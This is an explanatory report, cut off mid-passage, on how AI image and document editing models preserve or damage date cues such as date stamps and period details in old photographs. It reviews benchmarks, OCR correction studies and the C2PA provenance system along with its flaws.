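If a product already has a stated date for an image, it can check whether anything in the picture contradicts that date instead of guessing one. *AnachroBench* measures something closer to this. For each of 1,600 historical photographs, with and without an added modern object, models had to say whether the object was there and, separately, whether the scene fitted a stated country and period.

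Models often spotted the object without judging the scene inconsistent. When GPT-4o spotted the object in an altered picture, it judged the scene inconsistent only 74% of the time, compared with 91% and 92% for two Gemini 2.5 models and an average of 89% for people. Familiar objects were easy to overlook as evidence. Across all 18 models, when a model noticed a traffic cone, it rejected the period only 20% of the time, compared with 60% for a helicopter.

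For the benchmark, six models also had to explain their answers on a set of difficult pictures. They mentioned the modern object in 94% of the explanations for correct answers but in fewer than 9% of those for wrong ones. In most failures, then, the models judged the picture without taking that object into account. An editing product might do better by having the model first list the objects in a picture and then check the date of each.

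There were fewer false alarms than with the year-mismatch rule. When the added object suited the period, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still rejected 16% of the scenes it had read correctly, and GPT-4o rejected fewer than 1%. But these contradictions are large, since the photographs date from before 1930 and the modern objects from after it. Telling 1982 from 1992 depends on smaller differences, such as the shape of a car's headlights or the title on a cinema poster.

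### What current models can see

As of December 2026, no date-inference scores appear to have been published for GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. These models are probably better at dating images than the ones tested in *Seeing Time*, since they are stronger in most other ways. There is better documentation of how reliably they read the details that a date depends on.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. They asked each question several times and in four closely related versions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A stricter score requires 16 correct answers in a row, four for each version. On the visual questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90% by this measure, Gemini 4 Carbon 70% and Claude Fable 5.2 62%.

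These figures overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. None of the questions involved dating a photograph, but the models' weaknesses are relevant to that task. Mistakes in seeing the picture caused 73% of the wrong answers, and reading text in images was among the models' least accurate skills. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and procedural questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. More reasoning is therefore unlikely to correct visual mistakes such as a misread number plate.

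Many of the errors were also small, and in 40% of the cases Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Errors this small matter more in a date stamp than in a count of coffee mugs, because one wrong digit changes the date. A product that copies the stamp into a photograph's description should keep an unedited crop of the stamp with the description, so a person can check the reading.

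## Tests of whether editing models leave date cues alone

A model that reads a date stamp correctly can still damage it when editing the picture. Developers regularly test whether their models preserve the parts of a picture they weren't asked to change, and the best models now do well. But most of these tests measure how much of the picture survives overall, so they can miss a change to a single digit that alters a date.

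### How benchmarks score preservation

Benchmarks usually score carrying out the instruction separately from preserving everything else, because a model can do one without the other. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) tested 29 models on 2,388 edits, including visual puzzles in which the model had to draw the solution into the picture. On these puzzles, an older model, FLUX.1 Kontext Dev, averaged 1.27 for following the instruction and 3.98 for preservation, on a scale of about 1 to 5. It had probably left many of the puzzles almost untouched. The preservation score also covers the object being edited. If someone asks to make a car blue, the car should keep its shape, which is the clue to its model year.

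Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MIEScore*, had 15 people rate each of 36,000 pictures that 12 models had made by combining two or more source images. If $Q$ is the rating for visual quality, $F$ for following the instruction and $P$ for preservation, the overall score is

$$S = Q^{0.3}\, F^{0.4}\, P^{0.3}$$

Suppose an edited snapshot would score 80 out of 100 on all three ratings, but the raters take four points off preservation because the edit changed the year to 1983. The overall score falls only to 78.8. The raters might not notice the year at all, since they saw the pictures at 512 by 512 pixels. At that size, digits 60 pixels high on a scan 3,000 pixels wide would shrink to about ten pixels. GPT-Image-2 came first on all three ratings. Replacing text was one of the weaker tasks, because models struggled to keep the original typography and the fine details of the lettering.

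Many benchmarks now use a vision-language model as the judge. *MTEdit* (2026) instructs its judge to give 10 for perfect preservation and 9 if "only an extremely minor unintended difference is visible". A model that edited 100 dated snapshots, copying 80 date stamps perfectly but changing one digit of the year in the other 20, could still average 9.8 out of 10.

Automated judges are also less reliable at scoring preservation than at scoring how well a model follows instructions. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them with four human raters on 200 edited pictures. The chosen judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a rank correlation with the human scores of 0.84 for following instructions but 0.61 for preservation, where 1 would be perfect agreement. None of the other five did better on preservation.

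In *GEditBench v2* (2026), a judge compares two edited pictures and picks the one that better preserves the areas outside the requested edit, so a picture with the wrong date can still win if the other picture's date is also wrong.

A checklist works better for dates. In *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026), the scoring software lists checks for each picture before judging any edits, and these can include whether existing text is unchanged. "Does the stamp still read 14 SEP 82?" would be a good check, and an edit that got a digit wrong would clearly fail it. The list would need similar checks for the poster and the number plates, which a general-purpose checklist might leave out.

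These preservation scores penalise only unrequested changes. A model that changes 1982 to 1992 because the user asked for it loses no points.

### Counting the changed pixels

Xu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *PaintBench*, did without judges. They generated pictures of geometric shapes, along with instructions that have exactly one correct result, such as moving a shape 50 pixels to the right. Software then compared every pixel with the right answer. If $C$ is the number of pixels correctly changed, $W$ the number that should have changed but came out wrong, and $D$ the number that should have stayed the same but didn't, the score is

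$$\text{IoU} = \frac{C}{C + W + D}$$

The best of 11 models, Nano Banana 2, averaged 17.1%, and GPT-Image-2 averaged 16.3%. GPT-Image-2 did best at removing shapes (50.6%), which is the same kind of edit as erasing a date stamp.

The smallest edits caused the most unnecessary change. When the correct edit covered less than 32 by 32 pixels, perhaps the size of a digit or two in a date stamp, the typical edit changed 50 to 1,400 times as many pixels as required, depending on the model. At the upper end, an edit that needed to change 700 pixels would alter 93% of a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture.

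The test images were flat shapes on plain or striped backgrounds, and a slight colour shift across a plain background would not harm a date. *SR-Edit* suggests that many unrequested changes are about that faint. Still, the pixel counts are a reason to doubt that a small request has only a small effect on the file.

Pixel measures and AI judges can disagree about how well an edit preserves the source picture. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) tested a way of changing a model's guidance during part of denoising. In one version, structural similarity to the source picture, where 1 means identical, fell by a statistically significant 0.039. The preservation score from a GPT-4.1 judge also fell, but not significantly. The judge may have missed real damage, or the pixels may have changed in ways that did not matter. Neither score measures whether a word or digit changed.

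### Instructions about time

Yang and colleagues included 200 tasks that asked the model to show an earlier or later state of a scene. Some involved clocks and calendars, while others required knowledge of how tools or cities had changed. An edit counted as solved only if it got full marks for instruction, preservation and visual plausibility. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst and Nano Banana 2 tied for the best result, each solving 67.5%. On tasks that depended on evidence in the picture, such as a clock, FLUX.2 Max led with 69.2%.

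These scores measure how well a model can change the apparent time, but not whether it leaves the time alone when nobody has asked for a change. The ability to change it is useful to forgers as well as film studios.

Another group of tasks required models to update a number on a display. Yang and colleagues found that an edit could fail even when the number was right, because the model had made needless changes to the rest of the display. Similarly, someone who asks a model to correct one digit of a date stamp could get the right digit in a typeface that no camera of the period used.

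Edits about time may also change the background more than other edits do. *RS-RIE-Bench* (2026) tested edits to satellite and aerial pictures and found that models generally preserved the background better when instructions concerned space rather than time. Grok often rebuilt the whole picture, while GPT preserved the background best. An unrequested change to a neighbouring plot could mislead a reporter using such pictures to work out when a building went up.

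### Restoring old photographs

Sun and colleagues' evaluation of Nano Banana 2 comes closest to testing the request "clean up this photo". They ran 12 prompts on 35 test images from a collection that included old photographs and old film, and counted severe departures from the source, such as an added object or a badly distorted shape. These averaged 2 per 35 images (about 6%) for prompts that did not mention fidelity and 0.5 (1.4%) for prompts that did. The difference rests on roughly 15 cases in all, and a changed digit would not have counted as a severe departure.

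The prompt that produced the highest scores for visual quality also produced the lowest scores for similarity to the true picture. Viewers consistently preferred Nano Banana 2 to specialised restoration models, but Sun and colleagues found that neither these preferences nor the quality measures captured its over-enhanced details and inconsistencies well. A developer who relied on either could therefore sharpen the invented lettering on the cinema poster without making it more accurate. *HalluGen* (2025) similarly found that quality measures failed to detect invented detail in restored MRI scans.

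*Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) reports tests on artificially damaged photographs of people whose true faces were known. General-purpose models changed the face noticeably even when the damage was mild, and changed it more as the damage grew, because they had more to fill in. These changes matter for methods that date a photograph by how old someone looks. Models may also alter hairstyles, collars and number plates in this way, but the tests measured only faces.

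*Towards Archival Engagement With AI* used 33 photographs from an Arizona Historical Society exhibition about Tucson to compare three commercial tools for making immersive scenes or video. Skybox often produced historically inaccurate results when a scene included people and signs of their identity. LTX Studio was more consistent but introduced subtle distortions, and DeeVid was stable but changed little. The subtle distortions are arguably the worst for dating a photograph, since a curator is more likely to reject an obviously wrong scene. Because the tools transformed the photographs rather than repairing them, their errors are only indirect evidence about restoration.

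### What models put in the gaps

Tests of pictures made from a prompt alone give some idea of what an editing model might add where the source is illegible. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 pictures with three open models from prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". One picture set in the 1930s contained a laptop. To measure how often such errors occurred, they had a language model propose objects that would be out of place and three vision-language models vote on whether each one was there. The vote flagged 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's nineteenth-century pictures and 25% of its 1930s pictures.

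The vote agreed with the majority of human annotators only 75% of the time, so these rates are rough. The models also strongly defaulted to certain styles. Between 73% and 79% of the pictures set in the 1930s were in black and white, although the prompts did not ask for it. When De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić prompted one model to avoid monochrome and produce realistic photographs, its most common style for the 1930s became painting.

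Those models are now old, and nobody appears to have published the same test on the newest ones. More recent evidence is mixed. *TempViz* still found frequent lapses. In October 2026 tests by Yang and colleagues, the best model solved 60.3% of the time-related tasks that needed specialist knowledge, but these covered chemistry and astronomy as well as reconstructing historical scenes. Current models probably put laptops in 1930s scenes less often, but it is less clear that they would choose the right film for a cinema in September 1982.

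### Letters, minutes and scanned text

Language models can damage a document even when asked only to reorganise it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of opposite instructions, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging the files back in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original. The test used real documents from 52 fields, including genealogy. The table shows how similar the three best models' results were to the originals, with 100 meaning no loss.

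| Model | After one edit and its reversal | After ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |

The errors were severe but sparse, which makes them easy to miss. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each field, so that changing 200 grams of butter to 800 in a recipe would lower the score a lot. General measures of similarity, including a GPT 5.4 judge, accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in those scores. Laban and colleagues don't give a separate figure for dates. Newer models should do better, and few people rework a family letter twenty times.

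Archives also use language models to correct errors made by optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns scanned pages into text. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026), correction reduced errors in historical newspapers, and the best combination got 1.53% of characters and 4.93% of words wrong. Smaller models tended to add text instead of repairing it. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), however, every combination that included a language model did worse overall than the OCR software alone. One model changed the correct Latin word "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores".

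The two studies used different documents and software, so both results could be right. Even the better result, an error rate of 1.53%, would spoil about 6% of four-digit years if errors fell evenly across characters. Errors in digits are also harder to repair than errors in words, because the rest of a sentence shows that "tne" should be "the" but often doesn't help in choosing between 1892 and 1802.

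Researchers disagree about how much of the old wording to keep. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) describes a model that silently modernises vocabulary as "altering the source", but the competition favoured linguistic accuracy over exact transcription because it mainly aimed to make documents searchable. Modern spelling is acceptable in a searchable copy if the reader can click through to the scan, but a copy that replaces the scan should keep the old spellings because they help to date the text.

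No published test appears to check what happens to dates, or phrases such as "last Tuesday", when a model rewrites letters or minutes. Such a test would have to check whether each phrase still refers to the right day, as well as whether the words survive. Suppose a letter dated Thursday 16 September 1982 mentions something that happened "last Tuesday", probably meaning the 14th. If a model copies that sentence into a summary dated December 2026, "last Tuesday" points to the wrong day. If the model writes "on 14 September 1982" instead, the summary is clearer, but the date is the model's interpretation, and the writer might have meant the 7th. Keeping the phrase and adding the likely date in square brackets would avoid both problems.

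Readers also can't be relied on to notice when the language of a text no longer fits its date. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a small language model only on texts from 1800 to 1875, then gave two English scholars 20 passages, half genuine and half written by the model. One scholar identified all the model's passages, while the other took 40% of them for genuine. Both also mistook genuine passages for the model's, in 9 of their 20 combined judgements. One scholar accepted an imitation because it was boring and rejected a passage by Dickens because "brick-and-mortar" sounded like a phrase from the 1990s, although it was already in use in the nineteenth century.

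Two readers are far too few to estimate a general error rate, and both knew that some passages were machine-written, which may have made them suspicious. The Dickens example still shows a risk in correcting apparent anachronisms. A model that made the same mistake could remove a genuine period phrase when editing a text to look more authentic.

### Ways to protect the cues

For pictures, the most dependable method is to copy the original pixels back after the edit. If $x$ is the original, $g$ the model's new version and $m$ a mask that equals 1 where the picture should change and 0 elsewhere, the result is

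$$y = m\,g + (1-m)\,x$$

Wherever $m$ is 0, the output is identical to the original, whatever the model did there. Saving the output in a format that discards detail, such as JPEG, would still alter those pixels slightly. A mask supplied only as guidance doesn't guarantee that the model will leave an area unchanged.

Restoring the original pixels outside the edited area works well for removing a stranger from one side of a street. It can leave a visible seam if the model has shifted the scene or changed its scale, as Nano Banana 2 sometimes did when Sun and colleagues repeated a request. It also needs an area that is supposed to stay the same, but sharpening or colouring applies to the whole frame. A product could sharpen everything and then restore the original pixels around the date stamp, which would preserve the stamp the camera printed but leave it grainy beside the rest of the picture.

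Some edits need no generative model. Yang and colleagues built an agent that can choose between an image model and 12 fixed operations, such as drawing a line or replacing a label, which leave all other pixels unchanged. These operations are better suited to editing a label or a grid than to making a scene age. Adding a set of tools that included them raised the agent's success on logic puzzles from 14% to 32%, but its score on the time-related tasks fell from 58% to 50.5%.

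Software can also compare the visible text before and after an edit. To test their film restoration model, Lu and colleagues ran OCR on the restored footage and on clean originals, then measured how many characters matched. An editing product has no clean original, but it could compare its output with the file the user uploaded. If a date stamp has changed, the product can put the original pixels back. If OCR can't read a poster in the upload but reads it easily in the output, the model has probably invented the lettering, and the product could leave that area blurred.

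Undoing the damage later is much harder. Masud and colleagues show examples in which AI sharpening changed the characters in a text. Software couldn't reliably recover the unsharpened text image from the sharpened one, because inputs with different amounts of blur had produced the same sharp result. They therefore store extra data with the picture so that software can reconstruct the earlier version. Keeping the uploaded file is simpler but takes more storage.

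A program can list every date in the old and new versions of a document and show the user any that differ. Instructions to the model may also help. *A Multi-Stage Framework for Kuzushiji Character Recognition in Japanese Historical Documents* (2026) gives a correction prompt that forbids modernising historical spellings and character forms, or filling gaps without evidence. The results for Nano Banana 2 suggest that such wording reduces errors without eliminating them. Giving the model editing tools doesn't guarantee accurate edits either. When Laban and colleagues let four models use files and run code, the models' final scores were on average 6 points worse, though the tools were basic and the tasks required more than simple replacements.

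All these checks work best on stated dates, since implied cues such as the shape of a headlight are harder to identify.

### A direct test

A direct test would start with photographs whose dates are known from evidence outside the picture, such as a photographer's register. Unpublished family pictures would be best, because a model can't have memorised them. Specialists would mark every date cue they could find and note which were legible. Each model would then receive several editing requests for each picture.

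| Request | What should survive |
|---|---|
| None; the file is only saved again | Every cue |
| "Clean up this photo" | Every legible cue, with no new lettering in illegible areas |
| "Remove the man on the left" | Everything outside the area he covers |
| "Colour this photo" | Every shape, shadow and word |
| "Change the year to 1992" | Every cue except the year |

The last request would also show whether the model refuses or tells the user what it has changed. Adding "this is a film prop" to half of those requests would show whether the explanation affects the model's response. Each request needs several runs because outputs vary.

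Scorers would record each cue as kept, lost or altered. A single preservation score would not distinguish lost cues from altered ones, which matters because an altered number plate can mislead a reporter more than a missing one.

A second group of specialists would then date the pictures without knowing which ones had been edited, and nobody would see two versions of the same picture. If $t_i$ is the true date of picture $i$ and $\hat t_i$ the specialists' average estimate, the effect of editing on their error is

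$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big|\hat t_i^{\,\text{edited}} - t_i\big| - \big|\hat t_i^{\,\text{original}} - t_i\big|\Big)$$

A positive result means that editing made the estimates worse. A negative result means that editing improved them, which could happen if sharpening brought out a faint but genuine sign of the date. The comparison needs the originals because specialists also make mistakes about unedited material, as the two scholars did with Victorian prose. The specialists should also give an earliest and a latest date, so that the results show how often an edit led them to rule out the true date. An average shift of a few months could include one photograph whose estimated date moved by ten years.

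The test would have to be fairly large. If none of $n$ independent edits changes a date stamp, the true rate of changes could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. With 35 pictures, that is more than 8%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 pictures for each model and request.

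## Recording the date outside the picture: provenance systems in use

A photograph that loses its date stamp can still be dated if someone has recorded the date elsewhere. The obvious place is the image file, which can hold text and numbers alongside the pixels. Such a record is only as reliable as the person or device that wrote it, and it doesn't help once it is separated from the picture.

### Ordinary metadata

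Besides the Exif data that a camera writes, an image file has fields that editors and archivists can fill in by hand. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *IPTC photo metadata properties* lists one for the date an image was created, in ISO 8601 format. This format allows a year and month without a day, so the owner of the street snapshot could enter "1982-09" if they were unsure of the day.

The owner can also mark the file as a copy. *Digital Source Type*, a list of codes from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, includes one for media digitised from a photographic print. Anyone who then finds a 2026 date in the file has reason to think it is the date of the scan.

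The same list has a code named "Edited using Generative AI" and a milder one for algorithmic changes, such as sharpening, that leave the main content as it was. Either could be applied after a request to "clean up this photo". The milder code might be adequate if the model only sharpened the picture, but it would be wrong if the model also invented lettering for the cinema poster, and the software may have no way to detect that.

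These fields are as easy to change or lose as a camera's Exif data.

### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are signed records that make later tampering detectable. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), publishes the standard, and Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all take part. Version 2.4 came out in April 2026. Under version 2.3 of the technical specification from C2PA (2026), software that edits a picture builds the record in four steps:

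1. It writes a set of statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. They can cover the device, the edits, the source file and the date.
2. It computes a hash of the file and adds it to the statements, so the record no longer fits if anyone alters the picture.
3. It lists the statements, each with its own hash, in a document that C2PA calls the claim, and signs the claim with a private key. The statements, the claim and the signature together make up the manifest.
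4. If possible, it sends a hash of the signature to an outside timestamp authority, which returns a signed note of the time.

In simplified form, if $C$ is the claim, $k$ the software's key, $H$ the hash function, $A$ the authority's key and $T$ the time on the authority's clock, the signature $s$ and the timestamp $\tau$ are

$$s = \text{Sign}_k(C), \qquad \tau = \text{Sign}_A\big(H(s),\, T\big)$$

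The timestamp depends on the signature, the signature on the claim, and the claim on the hash of the file, so the edited file must have existed by time $T$.

To check the record, software recomputes the hashes, verifies the signature and looks for the issuer of the signer's certificate on a list of trusted issuers. C2PA (2025) describes a separate list for timestamp authorities. If every check passes, nobody has changed the protected parts since the signing. The statements in the record could still have been false when they were signed, and C2PA leaves readers to judge whether they are true.

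The list of edits in a C2PA record has to begin by stating whether the software created the content or opened an existing file. C2PA's implementation guidance gives the example of a newspaper editor who opens a photographer's picture, crops it and darkens its edges. The record lists the opening and both edits. Including the time of each edit is optional, and C2PA recommends but does not require listing edits in the order they happened. A record might therefore show that someone removed a date stamp without showing when.

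Later software is allowed to delete some statements, such as where or when a picture was taken, if it records which kind of statement it removed. It must not delete the list of edits or the hash. These rules therefore protect the history of the file better than the date of the scene.

The record also links an edited picture to its source. When the source has its own manifest, the new record should include it, and it can list the prompt given to a generative model as another input. The link identifies the source scan but does not contain it. The record can include a thumbnail of the source, but a date stamp would probably be too small to read in it, so the owner still needs to keep the scan.

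C2PA separates statements that the signer takes responsibility for from those that the software only gathered, such as text a user typed in. Under the specification, the signer does not assert that Exif data outside the manifest is accurate, even if the hash covers that data and makes changes to it detectable.

### One photograph, several dates

Suppose the owner scanned the 1982 print on 28 November 2026 and had a model clean up the scan on 5 December, in a program that supports Content Credentials. The full record could contain five dates, each backed by different evidence.

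| Event | Date | Where the record holds it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone took the photograph | 14 September 1982 | Text that the owner typed in | The owner's word, and the cues in the picture |
| The owner scanned the print | 28 November 2026 | Metadata from the scanner | The scanner's clock |
| The model edited the scan | 5 December 2026, 15:02 | The optional time in the list of edits | The editing company's clock |
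| The program signed the record | 5 December 2026, 15:03 | The claimed time of signing | The editing company's clock |
| The authority stamped the signature | 5 December 2026, 15:03 | The trusted timestamp | An independent clock |

If every clock is right, then

$$t_{\text{photo}} \le t_{\text{scan}} \le t_{\text{edit}} \le t_{\text{sign}} \le T$$

Only $T$ comes from an outside party, and like the earliest copy a reporter finds online, it gives only the latest possible date for the picture. That limit is tight if the picture was signed as soon as it was taken, but it leaves a 44-year range for the snapshot.

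The editing company could vouch for the date "14 September 1982" in the record, but it would have no basis for doing so. It should treat the date as text from the user, but then a user who types "1992" gets a record with an equally valid signature. That record would still list the edits and link to the source scan, where a reader could see the year 1982 if the scan survives and they can get access to it.

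If someone photographed the old print in 2026 with a phone that supports Content Credentials, the phone would sign the correct capture time, but the picture would seem to show a street in 1982. The record wouldn't show that the picture is a photograph of a print unless someone added the code for a digitised print.

An early timestamp is most useful against people who present old material as new. The C2PA guidance describes a man who takes a video of civil unrest that is several years old, strips its record, adds a fresh one and posts the video as recent. A news producer searches a database of records and finds the original, which has an earlier timestamp. Likewise, if the family timestamps the unedited scan now and a version with "1992" turns up in 2030, they can prove that theirs existed first. This would not prove that their version is accurate, because a forger can also register a picture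 early.

Letters and e-mails can have these records too. The specification supports PDFs and plain text, where software stores the manifest in invisible characters. A language model that rewrites a letter produces new text, so the product would have to write a new record and link it to the old letter.

### Flaws in the design

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues tested the specification and several products that implement it. They concluded that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism or legal evidence. Version 2.3 incorporates some of their suggestions, but they report that version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns.

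Golaszewski and colleagues found that someone can replace a timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Programs that check the record then display the new date without warning that it may not be the original. A properly working timestamp authority issues only the current time, so a replacement should make a record look newer, not older, but that could still help someone pass off an old picture as recent. The researchers recommend putting time evidence inside the signed statements.

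They also found that Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves location data outside the hash. C2PA allows this so that users can remove private details, but it also lets someone change them unnoticed. A reporter who relied on a false location to work out the date from shadows would get the wrong date.

Programs that check signatures can also disagree. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025 after someone used the camera to sign an AI-generated image. Months later, one program still accepted the signature and another rejected it, and neither reported the revocation.

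For old photographs, how long a provenance record stays valid may matter more than any of this. According to C2PA, a record with a trusted timestamp can stay valid indefinitely, while one without lapses when the signer's certificate expires or the issuer revokes it. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from an Arizona state pilot that passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Albums last for generations, so a family would need to keep a plain written note of the date as well.

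C2PA could repair most of these flaws in a later version. No repair would supply evidence about 1982.

### How far the records travel

In February 2026, C2PA (2026) reported that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. The figure comes from the body that promotes the standard, and it counts organisations, not pictures. Some cameras and phones sign what they capture, and Adobe and others offer software that reads the records. None of this shows what share of the photographs people see online have a record.

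Provenance records are most vulnerable when pictures are shared. According to the C2PA guidance, platforms that don't support the standard may routinely remove or corrupt the record, often because they resize each picture and save it as a new file. The guidance also notes that many news publishers strip metadata. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many records survive posting on the main platforms, so claims that they usually or never survive are guesses.

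C2PA's remedy is to keep a second copy of the record in an online database and look it up using the picture itself. The search can use a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the picture's appearance, so that resized copies still match. Because different pictures that look alike can also match, C2PA wants a person to compare the two before trusting the result. A snapshot whose corner date was changed from 1982 to 1992 would probably match the original scan, since the two differ in only a few hundred pixels out of millions. A careful reader would find the original this way and notice the changed date, but a careless one might attach the original's record to the forgery.

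The search can also use an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels that contains an identifier. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a watermark holds less information than a manifest but can last long enough to lead back to one. Google's SynthID, the watermark that helped fact-checkers with the Minneapolis and Kuwait pictures, shows that a Google tool was used but doesn't date the scene. At most, it shows that the edited file is no older than the watermarking tool. People can also deliberately weaken or remove watermarks.

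A missing record therefore leaves a picture's origin unresolved, according to the review, and almost every photograph from before the 2020s lacks such a record.

### The Panama archive

Archivists can add a signed record to an old photograph long after it was taken. Starling Lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI* describes a trial at Stanford with the work of conflict photographer Christopher Morris, whose nearly 700,000 images are stored in filing cabinets in a hurricane-prone area. The lab digitised 131 of his colour slides from the US invasion of Panama in 1989. The central picture shows an American sergeant, Raymond Cabacar, screaming during the fighting.

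The team linked the slides to related evidence, including contact sheets, passport stamps, press credentials, magazine pages and a recording of Morris describing the events. It hashed each file on arrival and recorded each fact about it, such as which contact sheet it belongs to, as a separate signed entry in a database that allows additions but not overwriting. To timestamp the hashes, the lab anchored them to the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. It also put C2PA manifests into the files. Archivists would recognise the links between the slides and the other evidence as a digital form of the archival bond.

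A sample entry on the lab's page gives 22 December 1989 as the time of creation and 3 November 2024 as the time of the entry. The blockchain supports only the 2024 date. Someone typed in the 1989 date, and the evidence for it consists of the notes on the slide mounts, the passport stamps, the army's papers about Cabacar and Morris's memory. That evidence is strong, and it would be equally strong without the digital record, although the signatures make later tampering easier to detect.

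The sample also shows how easily such records go wrong. A related entry gives December 1989 as the date the digital scan was last modified, but that is the date of the slide and cannot be the date of the scan. The creation time is 06:14 in universal time, or 1:14 a.m. in Panama. Perhaps someone entered a local time in the wrong field, or the entry is only an illustration. Either way, a form that requires a complete timestamp encourages false precision. C2PA's default time format has the same problem because it requires a date, a clock time and a time zone. An estimate such as "between August 1982 and May 1984" would have to go into a text description.

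Starling Lab claims that if someone strips the metadata or isolates the picture to change its story, the broken link immediately signals tampering. That holds for people who look the picture up in the archive, but not for someone who sees a copy without the metadata on social media.

The lab also quotes Manny Ahmed, head of the provenance company OpenOrigins, who argues that nobody can prove a picture is real without proving it existed before generative AI. The Panama archive is a good counterexample, because few people who examined the slides, the contact sheets and the passport stamps together would doubt the pictures, even though the archive's timestamps date from 2024, when image generators were already common. Ahmed's argument is stronger for photographs that were digital from the start, because they have no slide or print to examine.

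The main obstacle is the amount of work involved. The trial covered less than 0.02% of Morris's pictures, and the lab says its next task is automation. A family could do a small version in an afternoon by scanning prints 16, 17 and 18 with their backs and keeping the files together. The C2PA specification allows one manifest to cover a whole collection of files. Its example is a folder of AI training data, but a manifest would work just as well for an album and would preserve the order of the prints.

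### What people make of the records

An accurate provenance record can still mislead the people who read it. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, 2023) reports an experiment with 595 social media users in the United States and Britain. Participants rated images and videos in a mock Twitter feed, then rated them again with a button they could click to see each item's origin and edit history. Each time, they rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted the item and how much they agreed with a claim about what it showed.

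Both ratings tended to fall in the second round, and fell further for heavily edited items. This moved people closer to the truth in most cases, but further away in a minority that often involved honest media. Everyone saw the plain feed first, so part of the change could come from rating the same items twice.

That objection doesn't apply to a comparison between people who saw the same item with different kinds of record. Some records appeared complete, some showed signs of tampering, and some had gaps like those that editing in a program that doesn't support the standard can leave. People trusted an item most when its record appeared complete, less when the record had gaps, and least when it showed signs of tampering. Gaps made some people doubt accurate pictures.

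This puts old photographs at a disadvantage. The record for the 1982 snapshot can only begin in 2026, so it will always have a 44-year gap, however honest the family is. If viewers trust a picture less because of a gap, adding a record could make a true photograph less believable than having no record at all. A label such as "paper print, scanned in 2026; date supplied by the owner" would explain the gap, though the experiment didn't test such wording.

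Feng also notes that changing a few pixels, such as by turning an 82 into a 92, can alter a picture's meaning. C2PA lets software add a free-text description to an edit, which could record a change like that. Some participants wanted something similar, asking for clearer definitions of the edits and more detail about particular ones.

### What models make of them

An editing model could in principle use the date in a photograph's provenance record if the product passed it that record. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, gives some idea of how current models treat such records, although the study was about permission, not dates. Five systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, acted as a reviewer deciding whether a company could use a portrait of a real person under a policy that required that person's permission. Ren supplied the provenance record as ordinary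 text in the prompt, with no credential for the models to verify.

When the files showed no permission, the systems approved the advertisement in none of 29 runs without a provenance record, 5 of 30 with one, and 8 of 30 when the record also named the company as the copyright holder. All 13 wrongful approvals involved an AI-generated portrait of the person, and each time the model's reasoning was that an AI-generated picture does not show a real person. There were no wrongful approvals when the record described an ordinary photograph. The systems always followed an explicit refusal from the person.

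So the models used the records, but sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from them. The numbers are small and come from repeated runs with one person's face, so they are evidence that the mistake happens but not of how often. Models may also be able to use dates in a record, since one system identified that the portrait's creation date, 2 November, fell after the licence began on 1 October.

The study did not test editing, so it cannot show whether a record with the date 1982 would make a model more careful with the stamp. The wrongful approvals suggest that a record could backfire. If the family's scan already had the label "Edited using Generative AI", a model might treat the whole picture as fiction and fail to protect its date. A text record is also no harder to fake than the words "film prop". A product that relied on records should have ordinary software check the signature first and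 give the model only the records that pass.

### Provenance records in court

A family photograph can become legal evidence, for instance in a dispute over when a shop opened. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva explain in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) that courts first decide whether to admit an item and then how much weight to give it. In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party offering it claims it is. Under Rules 902(13) and 902(14), some electronic records and copies of digital data are self-authenticating.

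Hashes and signed records fit these rules well when the claim is "this is the file I scanned in November 2026". They do much less for the claim "this is the street in September 1982". The difference shows up in the rule for updating odds on new evidence. If $D$ is the claim and $E$ is the result of checking the record, then

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\text{not } D \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}$$

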